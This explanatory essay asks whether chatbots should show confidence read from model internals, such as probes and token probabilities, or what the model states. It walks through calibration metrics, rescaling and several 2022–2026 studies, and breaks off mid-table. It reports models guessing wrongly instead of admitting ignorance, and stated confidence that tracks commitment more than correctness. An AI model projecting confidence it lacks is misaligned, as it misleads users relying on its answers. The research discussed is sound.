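# Should AI products show confidence read from the model's internals instead of what the model says?

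## Where a confidence number can come from, and how it is judged

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained to continue text. A language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is right, so researchers have looked for ways to attach a confidence to each answer. This is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, for how likely the answer is to be correct. It can come from the model's own words or from measurements of the computation behind them, and the two can disagree.

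Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot whether a new painkiller is safe to take with her blood-pressure tablets, and it answers with a firm yes. A small program that reads the model's internal state estimates a 55% chance that this answer is right. The company could show the user that 55% in place of the confident phrasing. Whether it should depends a good deal on how the program produced the number and how reliable such numbers are.

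### Four sources of a number

The easiest number to get is the model's stated confidence, the certainty it expresses in its output. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical method. The model receives the question and its own full response, then rates its confidence from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain), and a script divides the score by 100. In other versions, the model gives its answer and the probability in the same reply. Both approaches only require sending text and reading the reply, so they work with any chatbot.

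Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns as it writes an answer. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, combine the probabilities of the tokens in the answer into one score by taking their geometric mean. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n). An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores the square root of 0.36, which is 0.6. Taking the root stops long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. To compute this score, a developer needs a model or service that provides the probabilities along with the text.

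But such a score measures how likely the *wording* is. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a history question, and a model may split its probability between the two phrasings even when it is confident in the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, avoids this problem with a measure called P(True). The model first proposes an answer and is then prompted to label it true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to the token for "true". P(True) therefore counts as an internal estimate, even though the model is prompted in words to judge its answer.

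Sampling consistency uses repeated answers to the same question instead of the probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) groups answers that have the same meaning and defines consistency as the share that fall in the largest group. If seven of ten replies about the painkiller are yes, the score is 0.7. The method uses only the model's text, so it is not an internal estimate in the sense used here. Each sample requires a separate run of the model. A model that makes the same mistake in all ten replies also gets a perfect score. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, sorts 27 methods of estimating confidence into these three families: token-level, consistency-level and self-verbalized.

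The probe is a fourth source, and the one behind the 55% in the example. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each token, the activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a list as input and returns a probability that the answer is correct. In its linear form it is a single line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The notation w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives 50%, and a sum of about 0.2 gives the chatbot's 55%.

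Developers can choose where to read h. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reads it at the last token of a prompt that asks about confidence, and trains a separate probe for each layer. It does this once before the model solves the problem, to estimate whether the model will be right, and once after, to estimate whether it was. Its non-linear probes did no better than the linear ones. Sarfati and colleagues instead pool the activations over the whole text, using either a plain average or learned weights, reasoning that no single position keeps all the information.

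The weights w and b are fitted to labelled examples. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers, marks each reply 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and chooses w and b so that p is high for the replies marked 1 and low for the others. The model itself does not change. For each of two models, Sarfati and colleagues trained on 11,835 examples, made up of three replies to each of 3,945 forecasting questions. They kept back 1,930 replies for choosing among probes and 2,960 for the final test. If the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model wrote "the FBI", a rule that requires matching strings will mark it wrong, so they had another language model judge whether the two meant the same thing. Kim and Kang used a more lenient string rule, which accepts a reply if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. Any marking mistakes carry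 over into the probe. Where nobody has settled the right answer, as with many medical questions, the developer has no labels to train on.

It is also unclear what a probe learns from these labels. Kadavath and colleagues added a classifier to a model and trained it to predict, before the model had proposed any answer, whether the model would get a question right. They recognized that the classifier might learn only how hard questions are in general, and nothing about what this particular model knows. To check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability trained on different text, and found each somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. This is evidence of self-knowledge, but only a modest amount. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that for questions of factual recall, a baseline that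 used only the prompt largely matched probes of the model's activations, so a probe's confidence number may reflect the question rather than the model's knowledge.

### One hundred answers, three signals

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) formally defines it as the condition that, for every p from 0 to 1, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, about 80 of 100 answers scored at 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

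A small example shows how much a signal's calibration can differ from its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and three signals each assign a confidence to every answer. Signal A is always 0.6. Signal B is 0.9 on 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Signal C splits the answers into the same halves as B but assigns them 0.95 and 0.85.

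| Signal | Confidence assigned | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.9 on one half, 0.3 on the other | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.95 and 0.85 on the same halves | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures calibration. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

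ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better. Signal A has one bin, at 0.6, and 60% of the answers in it are right, so its ECE is zero. Signal B's ECE is also zero, because the answers it scores at 0.9 are right 90% of the time and those it scores at 0.3 are right 30% of the time. Signal C is off by 0.05 on the first half of the answers and by 0.55 on the second, so its ECE is the average, 0.30. ECE groups scores into bins because real scores rarely repeat exactly and no finite sample can test every value of p. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers, so the two methods can give slightly different figures for the same data.

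AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The 60 right and 40 wrong answers here form 2,400 pairs. Under Signal A every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Under Signal B, 45 right answers are in the high half and 35 wrong ones are in the low half, so the right answer scores higher in 1,575 pairs. Another 750 pairs are ties and add 375, which brings the total to 1,950 out of 2,400, or 0.81. Signal C ranks the answers in the same order as Signal B, so its AUROC is also 0.81.

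The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who says 0.5 every time gets 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In the example, signal A states the overall accuracy on every answer and scores 0.24, which is the baseline for the other two. Signal B splits the answers into a group that is 90% right and a group that is 30% right. This lowers its score by 0.09, a quantity statisticians call resolution, to 0.15. Signal C has the same resolution, but its miscalibration adds 0.15, so it scores 0.30, which is worse than A.

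A user who sees B's scores and double-checks the 50 low-scoring answers catches 35 of the 40 errors. A has a perfect ECE of zero, but it gives her no reason to check one answer before another, and 50 random checks would catch about 20 errors. C would show her 85% beside answers that are right less than a third of the time, which is worse than showing her no score. But if users don't see the scores and a program uses them only to send the lower-scoring half of the answers to a pharmacist, C would work exactly as well as B, because the program only needs the order.

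### Rescaling

C's fault is easy to repair. Rescaling adjusts a score's scale after training, using a set of labelled answers held back from training. One standard method, Platt scaling, replaces the raw number z that goes into the sigmoid with az + b, where a and b are constants fitted to the held-back answers. With a at about 2.5 and b at about −5.2, C's 0.95 and 0.85 become 0.9 and 0.3, which is Signal B. Temperature scaling is simpler and divides the model's raw scores by a single constant, the "temperature". *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this doesn't change the model's accuracy. It would only partly fix C, because dividing a positive raw score by a positive temperature can't make it negative, so a confidence of 0.85 could fall towards 0.5 but not below it.

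Rescaling cannot help Signal A, because it gives every answer the same value and would still do so after any adjustment. Sarfati and colleagues point out that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an adjustment that preserves the order does not change it. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to fix poor calibration, provided that the questions in use resemble the labelled ones, but fixing poor discrimination requires a different signal.

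Training a probe already does something like rescaling, because it fits w and b to labelled answers. Stated confidence usually hasn't been rescaled. When a study reports a much lower ECE for a probe than for the model's stated confidence, part of the gap may therefore come from the labels, and rescaling the stated confidence on the same data might close it. AUROC is a fairer way to compare the two.

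### From image classifiers to chatbots

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues reported that this no longer held. They compared an older image classifier of 5 layers with a modern one of 110 layers. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The modern one was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. They argued that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce its training error further only by raising its probabilities. Temperature scaling corrected the problem on most of the datasets they tried.

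Kadavath and colleagues tested language models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and found the largest ones well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options by letter. Calibration improved with size, whereas Guo and colleagues had seen it worsen. Replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration. The result also applied mainly to models that had only been trained to predict text. After post-training, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and suit users, the probabilities looked miscalibrated until the researchers applied a temperature.

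Later studies compared a model's stated confidence with its probabilities, and their results conflicted. According to Kim and Kang's summary, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from samples. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities did better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

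Kim and Kang's own experiment suggests one reason for the disagreement. They tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text placed before each answer when they measured its token probabilities. When that text was the bare question, the token score's AUROC averaged 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. When it was the prompt that had produced the answer, the token score averaged 0.76. The reversal was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. A finding that internal scores outperform stated confidence, or the reverse, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompt the researchers used.

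*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found a similar weakness in stated confidence, which shifts with the format of the request. In that study, sampling consistency had about twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score of the signals compared, but it took about ten times as much computation. Ten runs per question is a lot of computation for a free chatbot with millions of users to spend on displaying one number.

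### Guessing in late 2026

None of this would matter much if models admitted when they did not know something. Some now mostly do, but others do not. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, runs a factual knowledge benchmark that asks each model 3,000 open-answer questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). This is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer.

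In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These are all leading models, so high ability doesn't require heavy guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it dropped from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

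The figure is a limited guide to confidence. A model that refused every question would score a perfect 0%, so the figure has to be reported with accuracy. It also counts a mix-up and a blind guess alike, and it doesn't measure whether the model's activations contained a warning sign when it answered wrongly. If they did, a product could use that warning in several ways.

In the painkiller example, the model answers with a firm yes, but the estimate read from its internals is 55%. The company could show the 55% in place of the model's own assurance. That number would have to be both calibrated and discriminating, because the user will read it as a probability. The company could instead retrain the model to write that it is unsure, which removes the need for a second number but uses the labelled examples to train the model rather than the probe. It could also keep the estimate hidden and use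 it to decide which answers need checking, for example by sending any medical answer below 70% to a reference database or a pharmacist before the user reads it. A badly scaled number can work here if it ranks answers correctly and somebody sets the threshold on real data. Or the company could show no score and leave the user with the answer and perhaps some sources to check. This requires no estimate, but the user still sees the firm yes.

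## The case for showing the internal estimate instead

To justify displaying the 55% instead of the firm yes, a company has to show that the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether the painkiller answer is right, and that the model's internals are a better one. Overconfidence alone wouldn't be enough, because the company could correct it by rescaling the stated number. People who want to replace stated confidence make the stronger claim that the number a model states mostly measures something other than correctness.

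### What a stated number predicts

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this claim with a design from animal research. A rat smells a mixture of two odours, goes left or right depending on which one dominates, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. Its willingness to wait shows how sure it is of its choice. Kumaran, who works at Google DeepMind, gave language models a similar task. In the first stage, the model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer in a separate request and rates how likely the answer is to be correct. In the second stage, it receives both again and must either commit to the answer, which then goes to a fictitious user, or abstain, in which case the user gets "I don't know". The first stage doesn't mention this later choice.

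The main rating scale had ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and Kumaran also tried numbers from 0 to 100. He compared these ratings with token-probability confidence, the probability the model gave to the option it chose, after temperature scaling on a separate set of questions. Four models answered without reasoning first: Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. The questions came from SimpleQA, a factual quiz that Kumaran adapted to give four options per question, and from the science and maths part of MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question.

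If stated confidence measures correctness, it should predict the later choice about as well as it predicts correctness, because a model that doubts an answer for good reason should also hold it back. Kumaran calls any excess the decision–truth gap:

gap = AUROC for commit or abstain − AUROC for right or wrong

On SimpleQA, with the labelled scale, the figures came out like this:

| Model | Stated: right or wrong | Stated: commit or abstain | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: commit or abstain |
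|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Gemma 4's confidence ratings barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, but about 80% of the time it rated an answer it later stood by above one it later withdrew. Across both benchmarks, stated confidence labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.65, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, the labels predicted whether the model would stand by an answer better than whether the answer was correct, with AUROC gaps of 0.05 to 0.26. For token probabilities, the gap exceeded 0.05 only for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o on SimpleQA. The pattern held when Kumaran removed a sentence urging caution from the second-stage prompt,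 even though GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%.

Such a gap could arise if stated confidence were a noisy measure of correctness and the model abstained whenever the number was low. The number would then predict abstention very well, because it drives the decision, and correctness less well. To test for this, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicts stated confidence from token probability, then subtracted the prediction from stated confidence. The remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. In the reverse test, what was left of token probability after removing stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, with a median of 0.69.

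Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. It could also be a recurring error, since a model that misjudges an answer in the same way when rating it and when deciding whether to stand by it would produce the same pattern. Either way, part of the number shown to the woman asking about her painkiller would have nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

Kumaran then looked at the activations of Gemma 4 just after it had answered, before it saw the second-stage prompt. A linear probe trained to predict whether the model would abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran then tested cause and effect by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations as it runs. To get the pattern, Kumaran averaged the activations over the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence, subtracted the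 average over the 100 with the lowest, and removed the part that overlapped with a pattern computed the same way from token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with. Steering with the token-probability pattern also changed how often the model abstained, so the decision seems to draw on both.

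The probe's 0.66 was no better than the result Kumaran got by combining the model's ratings with its token probabilities, so for these models the experiment is better evidence for using token probabilities than for displaying a probe's score.

The result is nearly the reverse for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Kumaran tested four of them (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode) on the same two benchmarks and two harder ones. Stated confidence again predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gap of 0.16. But in four of the seven combinations where token probabilities were available, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. For Qwen 3 on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence scored 0.70 and token probability scored 0.54. By the end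 of a long chain of thought, a model may be nearly certain which option it will write even if it had doubts along the way, which would make the probability of that last token a poor guide to correctness. A company with a reasoning model would therefore need an estimate that draws on more of the computation than the token probability does.

### Two directions in the activations

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of why a model might not state the better estimate, if its internals do hold one. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Moving the activations along that direction raises the probe's score, while moving them at right angles to it does not change the score. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular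 and −1 if they are opposite.

Miao and Ungar tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths, general knowledge, trivia and questions that invite common misconceptions. They had a model answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct answers as the target for one probe, because it is finer than marking a single answer right or wrong. This probe predicted the share from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A second probe predicted the number the model would state when asked only for its confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation on test questions and the second up to 85%. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

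That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a harder test. When they deleted ten directions that predicted accuracy from the activations, the stated-confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. When they deleted ten stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. The two sets of directions therefore overlap, but only slightly. Miao and Ungar conclude that bad stated confidence is a failure of readout, meaning that the information is present but the model doesn't use it when it writes the number. If so, a product could give users that information by displaying the accuracy probe's score.

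They also report that a model's calibration gets worse when one prompt asks it to both solve a problem and rate its confidence, an effect they call reasoning contamination. For this they computed the directions differently, by subtracting average activations for low confidence (or low accuracy) from those for high. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions agreed slightly, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so activations typical of high confidence were also typical of wrong answers. This is evidence only about the directions, since Miao and Ungar give no ECE for the combined prompt, and we don't know how much worse the stated confidence became. The name is also a little misleading, because their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the model hadn't yet written any reasoning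 that could affect the rating.

Their remedy still has the model state its confidence. A probe estimates the chance that the answer is right, and steering then pushes the model to state a number close to that estimate. On maths problems this cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Raw token probabilities had an ECE of 0.68 or more for all three models on the same problems, so a number isn't trustworthy just because it comes from the model's internals. A company could skip the steering and show the probe's estimate directly, which would be simpler and would leave the model's text unchanged.

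### A probe on a working forecaster

The demonstration closest to a real product comes from Sarfati and colleagues, who studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built to forecast news events. It reads a question and usually a few retrieved articles, reasons about them, and ends with a short answer and a probability. Although it is told in the prompt that it will lose points for misplaced confidence, it gives an average probability of about 50% and is right about 37% of the time. Changing how randomly it samples its words makes little difference.

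The researchers trained probes at all 36 layers and at seven points in the reasoning, with three ways of pooling the activations. Pooling with learned weights ranked answers well but gave overconfident scores. Covariance pooling gave the best results. It records how pairs of features in the activations vary together over the text, which a plain average loses. The researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that uses activations through the end of the reasoning.

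Readers of the forecaster's output would have been better off with the probe's number than with the model's stated probability. On 3,020 forecasts (302 questions, ten attempts each), the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probability. The stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 50% but far too high above it. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. The probe's estimates were close to the observed frequencies over the whole range. The probe was also better calibrated, by smaller margins, on two sets of questions unlike its training data, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports news and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera.

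The gap was wider for two general-purpose models not tuned for this kind of forecasting. The probe cut ECE from 0.287 to 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash and from 0.255 to 0.102 on GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models.

Some of the authors work at Goodfire, a company whose business is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and others work at Eternis, which made the forecaster. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors reviewed the results. Goodfire has an obvious interest in showing that models' internals are worth reading, but the paper also reports results unfavorable to the probes, including one on mathematics that is relevant to the rescaling question below.

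### Flagging invented details word by word

A forecast is one short answer with one probability, but the painkiller chatbot is more likely to write five paragraphs, with drug names, doses and perhaps a citation. A single 55% for the whole reply wouldn't tell the user which part to distrust. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it, so a product could highlight a suspicious name or date as it appears. Asking the model for its confidence after each word would be too slow, but a linear probe is fast because it reuses activations the model already computes.

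Getting labels is the hard part. The researchers had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude, Anthropic's model, search the web for each person, date, number and reference in them. Claude marked each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify, and the last two counted as invented. These labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked, and when the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the system caught about 81% of them and wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged details. An invented date may contain only one wrong digit, so the score for each name or date is the highest score of any token in it.

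On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how far their meanings scatter. The probe also scored 0.87 on medical questions from a benchmark it had never trained on, where semantic entropy scored 0.60. On short trivia answers, the methods' scores were much closer, and for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of the spread of next-token probabilities beat the linear probe, 0.94 to 0.92. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the long-answer figure to 0.90, but that also changes what the model writes.

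A test in the paper's appendix bears more directly on whether to replace the model's words than the 0.71 does, since that figure is for semantic entropy, not stated confidence. The researchers pointed the model to a sentence in its own answer and asked whether it contained a hallucination, yes or no. On trivia, the models judged themselves fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89. On long answers, where users have the most to check, the AUROCs dropped to between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models specifically for this task helped only a little.

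A probe's performance also depends on the kind of answers it was trained on. When tested on trivia, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on trivia. When tested on long answers, trivia-trained probes fell about 0.10 short of those trained on long answers, and adding more trivia to the training set didn't close the gap. Long answers are harder to label, because a person or a model has to check their claims, while trivia questions come with an answer key.

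If the company lets the linear probe raise false alarms on 10% of the real details, it catches about 65% of the invented ones. In a long reply with 35 real names, dates and doses and 5 invented ones, a user would see about three of the invented details highlighted, along with three or four real ones. A highlighted detail would therefore be about as likely to be real as invented. Obeso and colleagues say the method isn't reliable enough for production. The probe is also meant to detect invented details, so it will often miss a false statement that links two real things, such as one that attributes a real side effect to the wrong drug.

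Another of their results complicates the idea that a probe measures the model's own confidence. Probes trained on one model detected made-up details in text by other models almost as well, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC, so they can't be relying only on the internal confidence of the model that wrote the text. They may have learned which kinds of detail language models tend to make up, such as page numbers in citations. That would still be useful to a reader, but a label like "the model's true confidence" would be inaccurate.

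### Would rescaling the words do as well?

Much of this evidence compares a fitted probe with stated probabilities that nobody has rescaled. Rescaling requires no access to activations, and it would probably have been enough for the 8B forecaster. That model's stated probabilities separated good forecasts from bad ones as well as the probe did (AUROC 0.758 against 0.756), and only their scale was off. A short conversion table that replaced a stated 0.93 with 0.70, and a stated 0.75 with 0.44, would fix most of the error. For the forecasting questions, Sarfati and colleagues compare only raw numbers, so the probe's lower ECE (0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probability) doesn't show that a probe was needed. Rescaling would have helped less on the Al Jazeera questions, where the stated probability's AUROC fell to 0.587.

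The two GLM models gave different results. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked answers clearly better than the model's stated confidence did (0.783 against 0.691), and the lead held up when the researchers excluded replies that revealed a probability partway through the reasoning. Rescaling the stated confidence can't produce that improvement in ranking. GLM-4.7-Flash showed a similar lead at first, but its reasoning often contained a draft of the final answer. Among the 423 usable replies without a draft, the lead shrank to 0.055, with a margin of error that included zero. Most of that model's large improvement in ECE could therefore come from rescaling rather than better ranking.

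Sarfati and colleagues tested the model's stated confidence after rescaling on competition mathematics, using a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence. The rescaled confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (ECE) than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe was still better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. In this case, a company might choose the rescaled confidence if it wants to show users a believable percentage, but it would choose the probe to catch errors.

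The objection also applies to the improvements that Miao and Ungar report, because they rescaled their probe's output on held-out questions before steering but didn't rescale the confidence the model stated without steering. It doesn't affect their finding that accuracy and stated confidence lie in different directions, or the main results of Kumaran and of Obeso and colleagues, which rest on AUROC. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that a probe beat stated confidence on both AUROC and ECE, and argues for changing the source of the stated number rather than merely rescaling it.

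Rescaling a weak signal can also leave nearly the same number beside every answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* found that stated confidence can look well calibrated because it clusters near the model's overall accuracy, even when it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 4 got 58% of Kumaran's SimpleQA questions right, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Rescaling those ratings to match its actual accuracy would move nearly all of them close to 58%.

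## The case for training the model to state its uncertainty correctly

When a model's stated confidence is only weakly related to whether its answers are right, rescaling can't add the missing information, but more training might. The chatbot that now gives a firm yes to the painkiller question could learn to write "probably, but I'm not certain, so check with a pharmacist." This would replace the overconfident answer, which would stay on the screen if the product only added a confidence score.

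### Faithful uncertainty

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for fixing what the model says. Their goal is faithful uncertainty, which means that the uncertainty a model expresses matches the intrinsic uncertainty in its computation. Intrinsic uncertainty is high if the model would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would likely repeat its answer, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give a different one.

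Faithfulness differs from calibration. A model can be perfectly calibrated by stating its overall accuracy beside every answer, but faithfulness requires each hedge to match the model's uncertainty about that particular answer. A faithful model can still be confidently wrong. If its training text wrongly taught it that the painkiller is safe, and it would say so ten times out of ten, a firm yes is faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge will fix them.

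Yona and colleagues consider faithfulness feasible because it requires less than accuracy does. They doubt that models can separate their true answers from their false ones well enough to remove errors without also withholding many correct answers. But a model's uncertainty depends only on the model, so the quantity it has to report can be computed from the model itself. The model only has to detect an internal confidence of, say, 0.6 and put it into words, whether or not that figure corresponds to the truth. This argument shows that the target exists, but not that training will reach it, and the researchers concede that today's leading models are far from faithful.

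They also call faithful uncertainty "a form of honesty", because the model accurately represents what it knows and doesn't project confidence it lacks. They compare such a model to a doctor whom patients trust, even though she doesn't know everything, because she separates the diagnoses she is sure of from the hypotheses she is still testing.

Unlike a single score, words can also give the reason for the doubt. The chatbot might be unsure because the woman didn't name her blood-pressure tablet, or because it doesn't know how the two drugs interact. In the first case she can supply the name, but she couldn't tell from a score of 55% which case she is in. Yona and colleagues list explaining the doubt as an unsolved problem, since the model would have to trace where its uncertainty comes from.

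Supporters of this training acknowledge other difficulties. Models rarely express doubt without being taught to, so developers have to write training examples, and the labels in those examples can become wrong as the model's knowledge changes during training. If an example teaches "I don't know" for a fact the model knows, the model learns false doubt, and the opposite mistake teaches false confidence. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) addresses this by training confidence on several saved versions of a model, because training on only one may pick up features specific to that version.

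A model may also learn to hedge without assessing its own uncertainty. For example, it could hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name, which would look like self-knowledge on many tests. The ordinary post-training that makes a model helpful also tends to make it overconfident, so this training may damage the signal that the model is supposed to report.

### A reward for accurate confidence

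Much of the recent work on training stated confidence uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess costs nothing compared with admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

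R = 1[right] − (q − 1[right])²

Here 1[right] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. The reward is therefore 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one.

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If "yes" has a 55% chance of being right about the painkiller, saying yes with 55% confidence gives an average reward of 0.3025. Saying yes with 90% confidence gives 0.18, and saying no with an accurate 45% confidence gives 0.2025.

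Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from about two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested the trained model on six other question sets, covering trivia, common sense, science and maths. For comparison, they trained the same model with the ordinary reward and took its confidence from what it said, from a separate language model trained as a classifier, or from a linear probe.

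| Method | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
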